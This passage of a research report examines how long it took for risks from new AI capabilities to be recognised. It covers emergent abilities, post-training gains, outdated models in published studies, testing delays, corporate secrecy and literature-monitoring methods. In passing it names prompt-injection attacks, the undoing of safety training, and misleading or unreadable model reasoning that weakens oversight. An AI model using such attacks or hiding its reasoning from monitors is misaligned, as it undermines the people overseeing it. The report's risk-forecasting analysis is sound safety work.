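Most of the 56-month lag for undoing safety training passed before any widely used chatbot had such training. All four zeros in the "named" column come from OpenAI documents that announced an ability and a warning together.

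### Where the signals appeared

Someone who read only papers, but in every relevant field, could have seen the first signal for ten of the fifteen risks. For five of those, the researchers had described the danger in writing. Most of these warnings were easy to find, but the one about running generated code was in a description of how the Codex team scored its programs, where a reader interested in policy might well not look.

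The other five signals were results whose danger nobody had yet explained. GPT-2's translation score was poor, and readers had to work out for themselves that a model able to pick up translation from a few sentence pairs might pick up other things the same way. The reinforcement-learning papers of 2016 were just as public, but people who followed language models had little reason to read them.

The first signals for the remaining five risks appeared on hobbyist forums, on Twitter, in a company announcement and on a safety forum, so people who read only papers would have missed them. They would also have misdated some discoveries. Andy Matuschak's note *Chain-of-thought reasoning*, last updated in January 2024, treats the technique as a case study in AI risk because, by its account, the discovery came 19 months after the GPT-3 paper. That is roughly when Google's paper on the technique came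 out, but players of a text adventure had discovered it about two months after the GPT-3 paper.

Some early signals were in private security reports, which outsiders could not read. For example, OpenAI received a report that users could override a developer's instructions, and the flaw became public four months later.

### Abilities that stay hidden

One explanation for the delays is that the abilities were hidden, either because smaller models lacked an ability and showed no sign that a larger one would have it, or because a model already had the ability but nobody had tried the right prompt. The best-known debate on the subject, from 2022 and 2023, was mostly about abilities that appeared unexpectedly in larger models.

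Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022), in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, pointed out that a model's average error falls predictably with size, while individual skills can improve suddenly. Versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion weights added three-digit numbers correctly less than 1% of the time. The figure was 8% with 13 billion weights and 80% with 175 billion. Ganguli and colleagues compared this to the weather, where a seasonal average is easier to predict than a given day. They also discussed abilities that appear only with the right prompt, citing AI Dungeon, a fantasy game that players had used to get general access to GPT-3. The players had found their trick for multiplication 19 months before the paper appeared.

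In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. One example was a word-meaning test on which GPT-3 had done no better than chance. OpenAI's researchers had suspected that the model's design was the cause and proposed a different one. Google's PaLM then beat chance without that change, mostly because it was bigger. Wei and colleagues warned that risks might emerge in the same way.

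Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that most of the suddenness came from the scoring. Suppose a model's chance of getting each digit of an answer right rises steadily with size, from 50% to 70% to 90%. The share of five-digit answers that are entirely right rises from 3% to 17% to 59%, which looks like a breakthrough. But the average number of wrong digits falls evenly, from 2.5 to 1.5 to 0.5. In a large collection of tests, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under just two scoring rules, both all-or-nothing. When Schaeffer and colleagues used more test questions, small models that had seemed unable to do arithmetic did slightly better than chance.

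The dispute remains unresolved. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), by Zhengxiao Du and colleagues, objects that a smooth score can improve when a model has learned nothing. On questions with four options, a model that always assigns 100% probability to option A gets an average Brier score (a measure of squared error) of 1.5. A model that assigns 25% to each option gets 0.75, half the error, though it is no better at identifying the right answer. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, adds that performance on some tasks, such as modular arithmetic, still jumps whichever score researchers use.

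The most helpful later result is probably from *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), for which Zhao, Qin and colleagues trained hundreds of small models that differed only in their random starting points. At some sizes, most models either could clearly add longer numbers than they had trained on or clearly could not, with few in between. This split persisted under a smooth score, and it also appeared in 80 partly reset copies of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, a real language model. The jumps are therefore real, and any single series of models might show one, but the share of models that succeed rises gradually with size. If 30% of training runs at some size learn a skill, a developer who does only one run has a 70% chance of concluding that the size is too small.

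Predictions of capabilities remain poor in practice. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* and found smooth, predictable improvement in only 18 of them (39%). *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) still calls reliable prediction of this kind a challenge, and Bengio and colleagues report that researchers disagree about how unpredictable leaps in capability are. Their example of a leap is adding large numbers, which models managed once people prompted them to work step by step. Nobody could have predicted this from a plot of scores against model size unless they already knew the prompt.

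*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) gives some evidence that an ability can be predicted before it appears. The paper studies induction heads, components that find an earlier occurrence of the current text and copy what followed it, a simple form of in-context learning. In 30 tiny transformers, a simpler component always formed first, typically 975 training steps ahead, or about 15% of the run. A warning rule based on this simpler component raised no false alarms in networks that could not develop induction heads. Howe then designed an artificial language to defeat the rule, and the rule raised a false alarm in all ten such networks until Howe added a second condition. This is one author's work on toy models. The method also requires knowing which ability to expect and what precedes it inside the network, and for most of the abilities in this report, nobody knew either.

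The debate about sudden jumps in capability matters less for dating the lag than its fame suggests. A smoother metric helps only if someone is already measuring the skill, and before 2022 nobody had published a test of how readily a model follows instructions in text from a third party.

### Gains after training

Abilities that people bring out or add after training are closer to what happened in these cases. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, put such gains into a common unit:

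compute-equivalent gain = *C*′ / *C*

Here *C* is the computation used to train the model, and *C*′ is the computation that would have been needed to reach the same score by training alone. The survey includes techniques behind four of the five abilities.

| Technique | Test | Compute-equivalent gain | Extra training, as a share of the original | Cost of each use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solved examples in the prompt | SuperGLUE | over 26 | none | 5 to 50 times higher |
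| Chain of thought | many | over 9 | none | 10 times higher |
| WebGPT's browser | question answering | over 13 | about 0.01% | unchanged |
| Toolformer's tools | facts, mathematics, dates | over 20 | about 0.1% | unchanged |
| Agents | programming problems | over 10 | none | about 80 times higher |

Davidson and colleagues took these figures from other people's experiments and had little confidence in any single one. A gain on one test also may not carry over to others. The costs are more worrying. Davidson and colleagues cited an estimate of $50 million for the computation used to train GPT-4, and 0.01% of that is $5,000, so many people outside the original developer could afford to extend such a model. They therefore suggested a "safety buffer" below the level of ability that seems dangerous.

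The gains have continued since 2023. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025) estimates that the training behind OpenAI's first reasoning models improved results on several science and mathematics tests about as much as using roughly ten times more computation would have. Epoch AI calls its estimates highly uncertain, partly because these models also spend longer on each answer. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), AI models wrote software that guided a smaller model, GPT-5.4-mini, through its tasks and raised its scores by a large margin. Some of the best programs exploited regularities in the test questions, so part of the gain may not extend to other work. Still, people may no longer have to find every such technique themselves.

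The position paper *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) defines an ability as elicited if further training only makes a model do more reliably what was already within its reach, and as created if training brings new behaviour within reach. Step-by-step arithmetic in GPT-3 was elicited, since the model's weights had not changed. WebGPT's browser supplied information that no prompt could have drawn from the model. A developer could in principle find an elicited ability before release, but cannot test for everything that other people will later add.

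Hidden abilities explain only a small part of the delay for chain of thought, because the players had found it 25 months before anyone named a risk from it. They better explain the delay for the override attack, which nobody is known to have reported for about two years.

### No shared name

Something with several names, or none, is hard to search for. By early 2022, people had called written reasoning an "inner monologue", a "scratchpad" and a "chain of thought". The table of emergent abilities that Wei and colleagues published that June lists scratchpads and chains of thought separately and credits both to papers.

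A shared name probably speeds up work on a risk that somebody has already seen, but these cases suggest that it does little to help people see one. After prompt injection was named, systematic tests followed within two months and the version with planted instructions within five. The effect of the name is hard to separate from that of the publicity, because the name came one day after a striking public demonstration and just before the press coverage. Few-shot learning was in the title of the GPT-3 paper, but the paper's section on misuse left it out. Names can also mislead, as when forum readers applied "mesa-optimisation", then a 14-month-old term, to an experiment that gave little evidence of it.

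### The people who know and the people who worry

Early signals may have been missed because the people who knew about a capability were not the people concerned about its risks. Reinforcement-learning researchers knew in 2016 what alarmed a safety forum in 2020, and the players who taught GPT-3 to multiply were not thinking about oversight. There was no lag where the same organisation built a system and looked for its dangers, as with WebGPT and Codex, though these cases are weak evidence for this explanation.

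The GPT-3 paper is harder to explain. Its researchers had thought about both few-shot learning and misuse, but two outsiders who studied terrorism made the connection between them. Perhaps general concern about misuse is not enough to spot a risk, and someone also has to know the particular harm well.

If so, it matters whether specialists share a literature with the people who build models, and some still do not. Silva and Oduro looked at the four machine-learning conferences that publish most safety research and found that 30 of their 3,307 papers on safety or ethics between 2020 and 2025 focused on race. Most papers focused on race appeared at three other conferences, where safety papers are rare. Specialists there could understand a harm well for years without safety researchers hearing of it.

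### Harmless until combined with something else

Five of the eight late risks depended on something that was missing, or that hardly anyone used, when the ability first appeared:

- Propaganda needed a model that was good enough to be useful.
- Undoing safety training needed models with safety training.
- Planted instructions needed a popular assistant that read web pages.
- Misleading reasoning and unreadable reasoning both mattered only once people hoped to oversee models by reading what they wrote.

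This is the best-supported of the four explanations, and it makes the delays easier to forgive. Still, some combinations were foreseeable. By December 2021 researchers knew that GPT-3 followed patterns and instructions in its input, and WebGPT added text written by strangers to that input. But fifty abilities and product features make 1,225 pairs, nearly all harmless, and somebody has to pick out the few harmful ones. The explanation also does not fit the override attack, because companies were selling products built on GPT-3 long before anyone reported the attack.

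### Has the lag been shrinking?

The lags in the table seem to shrink rapidly, from two or three years for abilities that appeared from 2016 to 2020 to mostly zero or negative afterwards. If we use the earliest named risk for each ability, the lags in order of the abilities' first appearance are 4 months for in-context learning (counting from GPT-2), 25 months for chain of thought, −12 months for writing code, 0 for tool use and −27 months for changing attitudes.

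Five lags can fall in 120 orders. Of these, 14 are at least this close to a steady decline, so an order like this would come up 12% of the time if there were no trend, which makes it weak evidence. Dating in-context learning from the 2016 papers instead changes its lag from 4 months to 31 and lowers the chance to 4%. The result depends too much on one disputed start date to establish a trend, even before allowing for how the cases were chosen.

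Negative lags are also a poor measure of speed, as the figures for persuasion showed. As warnings accumulate, more new abilities will have a negative lag, whether or not anyone is paying attention when they appear.

Similar risks make a better comparison. For example, the lag was 14 months for instructions planted in web pages and 5 months for instructions planted in tool descriptions. The shorter lag is encouraging, but the people who found the tool-description attack already knew about the web-page one.

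## Do published papers and tests show what current systems can do?

Papers contained the first signal for ten of the fifteen risks, but a paper gives early warning only if the system it describes is still current. In fields such as medicine and law, the typical paper tests a model well behind the best one available. For papers that introduce new abilities, the main difficulty is instead that leading companies don't publish some of their work.

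### How old are the models in the papers?

The broadest evidence comes from David Gringras and Misha Salahshoor's audit *Frontier Lag*, in its September 2026 version. They searched OpenAlex, an open database of research, for papers on language models dated between January 2022 and April 2026. Of 112,303 candidates, they admitted 18,574 that tested a named model on a practical task, in medicine, law, education, coding, scientific reasoning or some other field. They then compared each paper's best model with the best one on the market at the time:

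gap = score of the best publicly available model on the test date − score of the best model in the paper

The scores come from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one number and sets GPT-5 at 150. The median gap was 10.45 points among the 12,668 papers for which a gap could be calculated.

The median paper's gap is 10.45 points. Gringras and Salahshoor compare this with the difference between two Anthropic models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scores 142.0, and Claude Opus 4.5, which scores 149.9. The models are one major version and one product tier apart, and the median paper's gap is about 1.3 times the difference between their scores. The best available score rose by about 12.5 points a year over the period, so the gap is equivalent to roughly ten months of progress.

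The gap between the models tested in papers and the best models available grew by about 4 points a year. Researchers were moving to better models, but only about two-thirds as fast as the best models improved. The median gap was 3.09 points in scientific reasoning and 12.63 in education. About 17% of papers tested the best model available.

The size of the gap depends heavily on when researchers ran their tests, but only 18.4% of the papers whose full text Gringras and Salahshoor could analyse gave a date. For the rest, they normally assumed a test date 180 days before publication when calculating the headline figure.

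| Test date | Median gap (points) | Roughly equivalent to |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed: day of publication | 14.84 | 14 months |
| Assumed: 180 days earlier | 10.45 | 10 months |
| Assumed: 365 days earlier | 3.83 | 4 months |
| Stated in the paper (746 papers) | 3.52 | 3 months |

Only the last row uses no assumed dates, and its gap is about a third of the headline figure. Most researchers may run their tests more than 180 days before publication, which would make the headline figure too high. Or people who record the test date may also take more care to use a recent model, which would make the 746 papers unusually good. The audit cannot separate these explanations, so we can safely conclude that papers trail the best models, but not by how much.

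The delay before publication adds to the lag for readers. In April 2023, the models in newly published papers were on average 7.6 points behind the best model available that month. Three years later, the average gap was 22.5 points.

Old models are only part of the problem, and the same model can also do much better or worse depending on how researchers set it up. Among papers that tested a model with an optional reasoning mode, 2.2% of abstracts and 21.2% of full texts made clear whether it was on. If nine poorly chosen settings each reduce a model's performance by a tenth, and the losses are independent, the model performs at only 39% of its full level (0.9⁹). Yet Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5% of abstracts state their conclusions about "AI" or language models in general, and that this is becoming more common.

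### What the gap does not show

A paper about an old model can still be right about new ones. Gringras and Salahshoor did not repeat the experiments, so they don't know how many conclusions would no longer hold with a better model. They did compare the models tested in papers with negative and positive conclusions, and found no clear difference in capability. If the negative papers had tested weaker models, that would suggest that outdated models explain many reported failures. A study of an older model is also what a hospital needs if it uses that model.

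The audit's scope is a more serious limit here. It leaves out papers that test only a developer's own unreleased models, and papers that develop a prompting technique without trying it in an applied field. New abilities often appear in such papers, including those on WebGPT and chain-of-thought prompting. The ten-month gap therefore measures how slowly other fields take up new models, and is little evidence of how long a new ability takes to be published.

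Relying on published studies might delay specialists in recognising a risk. Terrorism researchers connected few-shot learning with extremist propaganda within four months because they tried GPT-3 themselves. A doctor or lawyer who relies on the published studies in their own field would be judging the dangers of a model that newer ones have already replaced.

In *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research*, Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif (2026) mapped 11,628 records from PubMed, a database of medical papers. They measured the time from the release of the newest model named in a paper to the paper's publication. The average rose from about 4 months in early 2023 to about 18 months in mid-2026. It would have risen even if researchers had kept using the same models, because those models were getting older. Bin Tareaf and colleagues estimate that the move to newer models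 offset only 56% of the rise that aging alone would have caused.

The most rigorous studies tested some of the oldest models. The model was 21 months old in the median randomised trial and 3 months old in the median preprint. Half of the trials also did not specify which version of the model they tested.

Bin Tareaf and colleagues attribute the lag in randomised trials to the choice of model rather than to slow research. They found that 62% of the randomised trials tested a model family that its developer had discontinued, compared with 16% of preprints. Among studies of families still in development, trials were no further behind than other work. But this comparison includes only 22 trials, and it is flawed because a trial that begins with a current model and takes two years may well finish after the developer has discontinued that model. It would then look like a trial that chose an obsolete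 one. Slow research could therefore produce much of the pattern.

### Why tests can also be late

Developers and governments need not wait for academic papers, since they can test a model themselves. They may still be slow to learn that it has passed a danger threshold. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* models testers who go by the most dangerous thing they have seen a system do. If their tests are equally sensitive at every level of danger, then

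P(testers have noticed) = 1 − exp(−*r* × (*y* − *y*\*))

where *y* is the system's true level of danger, *y*\* is the threshold and *r* is the sensitivity of the tests. At the moment the system reaches the threshold, *y* equals *y*\* and the chance of noticing is zero. One unit beyond it, the chance is 39% if *r* is 0.5 and 86% if *r* is 2. Better tests shorten the delay but cannot remove it.

*On Forecasting Lags in AI Risk Evaluation* (Bova, 2025) simulates how a limited budget affects the testing of AI models. The simulation defines a model's ability as the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a person. That length doubles about every seven months, a trend Bova took from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. A task that is twice as long costs about twice as much to run. A full test ranges from tasks the model completes 90% of the time to tasks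 it completes 10% of the time, and testers who can't afford all of them drop the hardest first.

Suppose a full test runs from one-hour tasks to 64-hour tasks, with the same number of tasks for each doubling in length. Half the budget then pays for tasks of up to 32.5 hours:

1 + 0.5 × (64 − 1) = 32.5

With a tenth of the budget, the limit is 7.3 hours. Most of the money goes to the longest tasks, which are also the ones that would show whether the model has become dangerous.

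Bova compared two ways of drawing a conclusion from the results. The first, meant to represent what testers usually do, is a weighted score that adds up the success rates at each level of difficulty and gives harder levels more weight. The second is a logistic estimate, which fits a curve to the results to find the task length at which the model would succeed half the time.

An invented example shows why the choice matters. A model completes 90% of one-hour tasks, 75% of four-hour tasks and 50% of 16-hour tasks. With weights of 1, 2 and 3, its score is

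1 × 0.9 + 2 × 0.75 + 3 × 0.5 = 3.9

If the testers drop the 16-hour tasks, the same model's score falls to 2.4. If they had set the alarm at 3.9, no model could trigger it, because perfect results on the remaining tasks add up to only 3. The testers can still make the logistic estimate without the 16-hour tasks. The model's odds of success are 9 to 1 on one-hour tasks and 3 to 1 on four-hour tasks, so they fall to a third each time the task gets four times longer. At 16 hours they should be 1 to 1, which is a 50% chance of success.

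The simulation gave the same result on a larger scale. Bova set the threshold at tasks of 2²⁰ seconds, about 12 days, and simulated a test every three months from 2025 to 2030. The weighted score worked well only with nearly the full budget. With less money it crossed the threshold late, and in a growing share of runs it never crossed it. The logistic estimate showed no such delay, even after large budget cuts.

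This is a good argument for recording how hard each task is, but the comparison was not quite fair. The simulated models are all built to follow a logistic curve with the same slope, although Bova found that the slopes of real models vary a good deal. An estimate from short tasks could be badly wrong for a real model that does well on them but fails on long ones. The simulation also leaves out poor elicitation, which would lower both estimates. And it assumes that somebody has already decided which ability to test, the step that took longest for most of the fifteen risks.

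Government testing has some of these weaknesses. The UK AI Security Institute spent about two years testing more than 30 systems before it published its first analysis of the trends. It withholds details of its most dangerous tasks to prevent misuse, and acknowledges that it may generally underestimate what models can do at their best. On one software benchmark in late 2024, the best agents that outsiders had built around existing models succeeded almost 40% more often than the best model with a basic set-up. The difference has since narrowed, though the institute is unsure why.

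### What companies keep to themselves

Nobody can count the papers that companies decide not to write, so evidence on unpublished research is indirect. In *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026) used a language model to classify 56,800 papers from five leading AI conferences between 2014 and 2024. The share with at least one industry author peaked between 2018 and 2021 and has fallen noticeably since. Companies may still be publishing as many papers as before, though, because the conferences grew tenfold over the decade. Coakley and colleagues suggest that companies have become more reluctant to publish the work closest to their products, and that what they still submit may be essentially academic research.

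*Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) reports a similar decline after 2020 in the share of top conference papers with industry funding. It cautions that companies can do influential research without peer review. Its data end in 2022, so neither study covers the past two years.

The evidence for those years is mostly press reports. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had tightened its rules on publication. Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) quotes the main points, including a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. One DeepMind researcher could not imagine the company now releasing the transformer papers, which described the design behind almost every current language model. According to Joshua Berkowitz's blog post about the report, *Shifting Tides*, DeepMind replied that it still publishes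 hundreds of papers a year and that the new process spares researchers wasted effort.

Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reports that researchers told a newspaper DeepMind had held back research showing Google's models performing worse than others, as well as research on weaknesses in OpenAI's models. These are anonymous accounts from one company, but if they are accurate, DeepMind's published papers omit some of the results that someone looking for risks would most want to read.

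An embargo reduces the time outsiders have to prepare for a risk, but it does not lengthen the recognition lag, which starts when an ability becomes public. If a company waits six months to disclose an ability that becomes dangerous 24 months after its discovery, everyone else has 18 months to notice the risk and prepare.

Documentation for a new model can also come late. Google released a public preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro and published a six-page summary of the model's properties and tests three weeks later. Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025) reports that a group of lawmakers thought this broke a commitment the company had made at an international summit. They also complained that the summary lacked substantive detail about outside testing. Google DeepMind defended its conduct.

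Companies have become more secretive about how they make their models. The United Nations University summarises figures showing that industry produced over 90% of notable models in 2025. Companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose how much data they used to train several of the largest of these, or how long the training took. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) cites the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores developers on what they disclose. The average score rose from 37 out of 100 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, and AlgeriaTech reports that it then fell to 40. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) suggests that large companies tend to score in the middle because they want to avoid an embarrassing score but gain little from a high one.

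Companies like to advertise what their models can do, so secrecy about methods does not by itself hide abilities. But it does make them harder to foresee, because an outsider who knows that a training method works can ask what it will produce at ten times the scale and which competitors will have it next year.

### Models that stay inside the company

A company can also use a model for months before anyone outside knows what it can do. The delay had a good purpose in GPT-4's case, because OpenAI spent six months on safety work before releasing it. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's staff used its Mythos model widely during the later stages of its development. But internal use doesn't have to mean secrecy. Anthropic published detailed test results for Mythos before releasing it, including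 a large jump in the model's cyber abilities.

The law requires developers to publish little about their internal models. California's SB 53 requires them to send the state quarterly summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. The EU's code of practice asks developers to describe how they use a model in their own work. Neither specifies which details about internal models developers must disclose, or what they must make public. Charnock and colleagues propose that developers report benchmark scores for their internal models after every major update, and at least every 90 days. They acknowledge that this could be a burden but doubt it would be a heavy one, because developers already report such scores when they release a model. They also want companies to disclose how much of their computing power goes to internal models. Publishing the details could reveal a company's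 strategy and push competitors to go faster, so they suggest publishing only a summary and giving sensitive details to regulators or trusted outsiders in confidence.

In the interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), half of the 20 participants who gave a clear answer thought companies would keep models that can do AI research to themselves, and 20% expected a public release. Others gave reasons companies might not keep them private, noting that companies need revenue, employees leak, and the industry likes to boast. The sample is small, and a company could also keep the full model and sell a weaker version.

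### Which abilities still appear first in papers?

Published papers are still a good source of new ways to use existing models. Anyone with access to a model can discover a prompting trick, connect a new tool or find an attack, and no company can hold back the result. Chain-of-thought prompting and planted instructions are both examples, although hobbyists found the first before any academic did. Some of this research needs a model's weights, so outsiders depend on open models for it. The UK AI Security Institute cites estimates that open models were four to eight months behind the best closed models in 2025.

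Papers are also the main source of evidence for effects that only an experiment can establish, such as whether a chatbot changes people's minds. The publication date shows when researchers measured the effect, but the ability may be years older.

Abilities that come from a new training method or a much larger model now tend to appear first inside a company, and the public learns of them from a product launch. OpenAI's reasoning models are the clearest example. If its chief scientist's account is accurate, the company had convincing results more than a year before it released o1. Someone who read every published paper during that time could have learned that written reasoning helps models solve problems, but not that OpenAI had found a way to train models to reason much better.

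## How does literature monitoring work, and how has it done in other fields?

Literature monitoring is the regular, systematic screening of new research for early signs of a capability or a risk. Some new AI abilities still appear first in papers, but they have to be found among the more than 10,000 computer science preprints that come out each month. Other fields have used literature monitoring for years, and some researchers have checked how the warnings turned out. Their results suggest that experts can spot important developments early at little cost, and that much of the delay often comes after a warning is published.

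| Method | What goes in | What comes out | What people decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert horizon scanning | Suggestions from specialists and their contacts | A short ranked list of topics | Nearly everything, including what to suggest and what to drop |
| Detecting growth in publication data | Millions of papers and the citations between them | Groups of papers, or technical terms, that are growing fast | How fast is fast, and whether a growing topic matters |
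| Forecasting growth | The same data over many years | Groups likely to grow fast in the next few years | The same, plus how many wrong forecasts to accept |
| Screening by language models | The text of papers, news or posts | Labels, summaries or alerts | What to look for, and what to do about each alert |

### Asking experts

One well-documented example is an annual horizon scan for nature conservation, which began in 2009 after conservationists overlooked the environmental costs of biofuels. Sutherland and Ockendon (2019), in *Conservation issues on the horizon*, recall that President George Bush announced a biofuels programme in 2006 and the European Union adopted similar policies. Conservationists had not discussed the environmental costs, which became apparent only much later. It seemed that they might have foreseen the problem if they had been looking for it.

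The method is a modified form of the Delphi technique, in which a panel scores items privately, discusses them and scores them again. Sutherland, Butchart and colleagues, in *A horizon scan of biological conservation issues for 2026*, describe the latest round:

1. The 26 panellists, who were scientists, practitioners and policymakers, consulted an estimated 700 people and submitted 96 issues. The organisers removed six that were out of scope and merged duplicates, which left 88.
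2. Each panellist privately scored every issue from 1 to 1,000 for novelty and likely impact over the next 5 to 10 years. The organisers used three versions of the list in different orders, so that tiredness would not always count against the same issues.
3. The organisers converted the scores to ranks and kept 35 issues. They set aside issues that more than 55% of the panel had already heard of, though panellists could ask to keep one they thought important enough.
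4. Each panellist looked into four or five issues that somebody else had submitted, and the panel debated all 35 at a workshop.
5. The panellists scored each issue again after discussing it, and the 15 with the best median ranks made the published list.

The median limits the influence of any one person. If five people rank an issue 3, 5, 8, 10 and 80, its mean rank is about 21 but its median is 8. But a danger that only one panellist understands will rank poorly unless that person persuades the others at the workshop. Sutherland and Ockendon also say they have struggled to find people who know a wide range of new technologies. The exercise is cheap, with a yearly budget of £9,000 when they wrote.

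*Ten years on* (Sutherland, Fleishman and colleagues, 2019) used scientific papers and news coverage to check what had become of the 15 topics from the first scan. Five appeared to have had widespread effects, including microplastic pollution and synthetic meat. Six had moderate effects, one had little effect and three had not emerged. In total, 11 of the 15 topics (73%) had at least a moderate effect. With so few topics, the panel's underlying success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 48% to 89%.

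This is a good record, though Sutherland and Ockendon slightly overstate it when they say that almost all the topics had become more important. The organisers were also assessing their own work. More seriously, checking only the chosen topics shows how many warnings were right but not how many important developments the panel missed, so failing to foresee another development like biofuels would not lower the score.

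Vague topics are even easier to count as successes. The 2026 panel looked back at six issues from the 2016 scan and highlighted the rapid development of "artificial superintelligence". AI has advanced quickly, but the effects the panel describes come from ordinary AI tools, such as programs that identify species and process sound recordings. Sutherland and Ockendon themselves find that the best issues are specific, such as invasive lionfish colonising the Atlantic.

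### Finding and forecasting growth

Bibliometric methods start from publication records instead of opinions. In Klavans, Boyack and Murdick's *A novel approach to predicting exceptional growth in research* (2020), an algorithm sorted about 43 million papers into 104,677 groups, using roughly a billion citations between them. Papers in a group mostly cite each other, so each group tends to correspond to a research problem. Klavans and colleagues then calculated each group's share of all papers published in a year, and how fast that share grew:

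growth rate = (share in target year / share in peak year)^(1 / years between) − 1

The peak year is the year in which the group has had its highest share of papers so far, so a group that is only recovering from a dip doesn't count as fast-growing. The target year is three years after the forecast, and growth above 8% a year counts as exceptional. For example, a group that peaks in the forecast year at 20 of every million papers and reaches 26 three years later has grown by 9.1% a year and qualifies. Reaching only 25 would put its growth at 7.7%, below the threshold, so in a small field a few papers can determine whether a group qualifies.

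Forecasting growth is much harder than measuring past growth, which only takes counting. From 2011 to 2017 IARPA, which funds research for the American intelligence agencies, ran a programme called FUSE to detect emerging technologies two to five years ahead, using papers and patents in English and Chinese. Its founding manager, who co-wrote the 2020 paper, found that the main challenge was defining and measuring success. Researchers compared FUSE's rankings of document groups with expert opinion, and its rankings of new technical terms with how much people later used them. Small counts distorted the growth rates, and information from later years leaked into the data used to train the forecasts. Tracking terms also works only once people have settled on a term.

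The programme eventually adopted a standard from storm forecasting:

critical success index = hits / (hits + false alarms + misses)

Forecasters who predict a major storm three days ahead are right about one time in three, and they miss about half of the storms. For each hit there are two false alarms and one miss, so hits make up 1/4, or 25%, of the total. Klavans and colleagues used this 25% as the pass mark for their own forecasts, which passed in six of nine major fields of science and in 10 of 11 computing disciplines. Passing is an achievement, but a set of forecasts can pass even when two out of three are wrong.

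Later results were worse. Georgetown University's CSET used a simple four-parameter model of this kind in its public Map of Science. According to ETO's *Predicting Areas of Extreme Growth with the Map of Science*, only about 10% of the groups it flagged went on to grow exceptionally. Fewer than 9% of all groups in ETO's data grow that fast, so if the true share is close to 9%, the model was hardly better than picking groups at random.

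ETO has replaced the model with a neural network that uses 141 features of each group, and reports large gains. It tested the network on groups the network had not seen, but from the same years as its training data, 2015 to 2022. Predicting a new period is harder, because a pandemic or a popular product can change what researchers publish. Forecasts from data updated in July 2026 cover 2026 to 2028, so nobody can fully check them before 2029. Even a correct forecast only predicts that a topic will grow, and people still have to judge whether it is dangerous.

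### Papers that nobody cites

Methods that look for growth cannot catch a paper that everyone ignores. Anthony van Raan, a researcher at Leiden University, called papers that attract few citations for years and then suddenly many "sleeping beauties". Van Raan (2004), in *Sleeping Beauties in science*, found very few of them. Of about a million articles from 1988, 48 averaged at most one citation a year for ten years and then received more than 20 in the next four. The number of such papers roughly follows

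*N* ∝ *s*^−2.7 × *c*^2.5 × *w*^−6.6

where *s* is the number of years asleep, *c* the citations during sleep and *w* the citations after waking. Doubling *w* makes a sleeping beauty about 97 times rarer.

The most extreme case was a 1986 physics paper by Larry Romans that nobody else cited for ten years. Joseph Polchinski then rediscovered what it described, and a colleague remembered Romans's paper, probably because it came from the same institute.

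Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015), in *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science*, studied 22 million papers and concluded that late recognition is not exceptional. They drew a straight line from a paper's citations in its first year to those in its best year, and added up how far the paper fell short of the line:

*B* = sum over each year *t* up to the best year of (*ℓₜ* − *cₜ*) / max(1, *cₜ*)

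Here *cₜ* is the number of citations in year *t* and *ℓₜ* is the height of the line. A paper with no citations in years 0 to 9 and ten in year 10 has shortfalls of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 9, so *B* is 45. A paper whose citations rise steadily to the same peak has a *B* of zero. A score of 45 is high enough for the top 1% of the 22 million papers, but that is still about 220,000 papers. Both studies found a continuous range from mild to extreme cases, so they disagree mainly about where to set the cutoff.

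Even a famous scientist's paper can go largely uncited for decades. Citations to a 1935 paper on quantum mechanics by Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen did not surge until 1994. Edwin Wilson's 1927 formula, which produced the range of 48% to 89% for the conservation scan, had to wait until 1999. For about 80% of the top 1,000 sleeping beauties, at least three-quarters of the citations came from outside the paper's own discipline. A monitoring team drawn from one field could easily overlook how such a paper might be used.

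Neglected papers don't necessarily contain many missed warnings. Burrell (2005), in *Are "sleeping beauties" to be expected?*, argues that papers may gain citations late by chance, since models that treat citation as random also produce some of these "sleeping beauties". Van Raan told the Brazilian magazine Pesquisa FAPESP that most unnoticed articles will stay unnoticed "simply because they are not interesting". The magazine also reports a van Raan study in which 16% of sleeping beauties in physics awoke when patents mentioned them, so monitoring patents might catch a few that academic citations miss.

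### Language models as readers

A language model can read a paper on the day it appears, before anyone has cited it. People write a description of what they are looking for, and a program gives the model the title and abstract, or the full text, of each new paper. The model labels each paper as relevant or not, and people check the ones it flags.

Literature monitoring is hard mainly because relevant papers are rare. Suppose 20 of 10,000 new papers describe an ability with a plausible risk. A model that catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 5% of the rest will produce 18 correct alerts and 499 false ones, so only 3.5% of the alerts are correct. A person who spends ten minutes on each alert can still check them all in about 86 hours, roughly half a month of full-time work. If a second automatic check removes 90% of the false alerts and keeps all the correct ones, 68 papers remain, about a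 quarter of them relevant.

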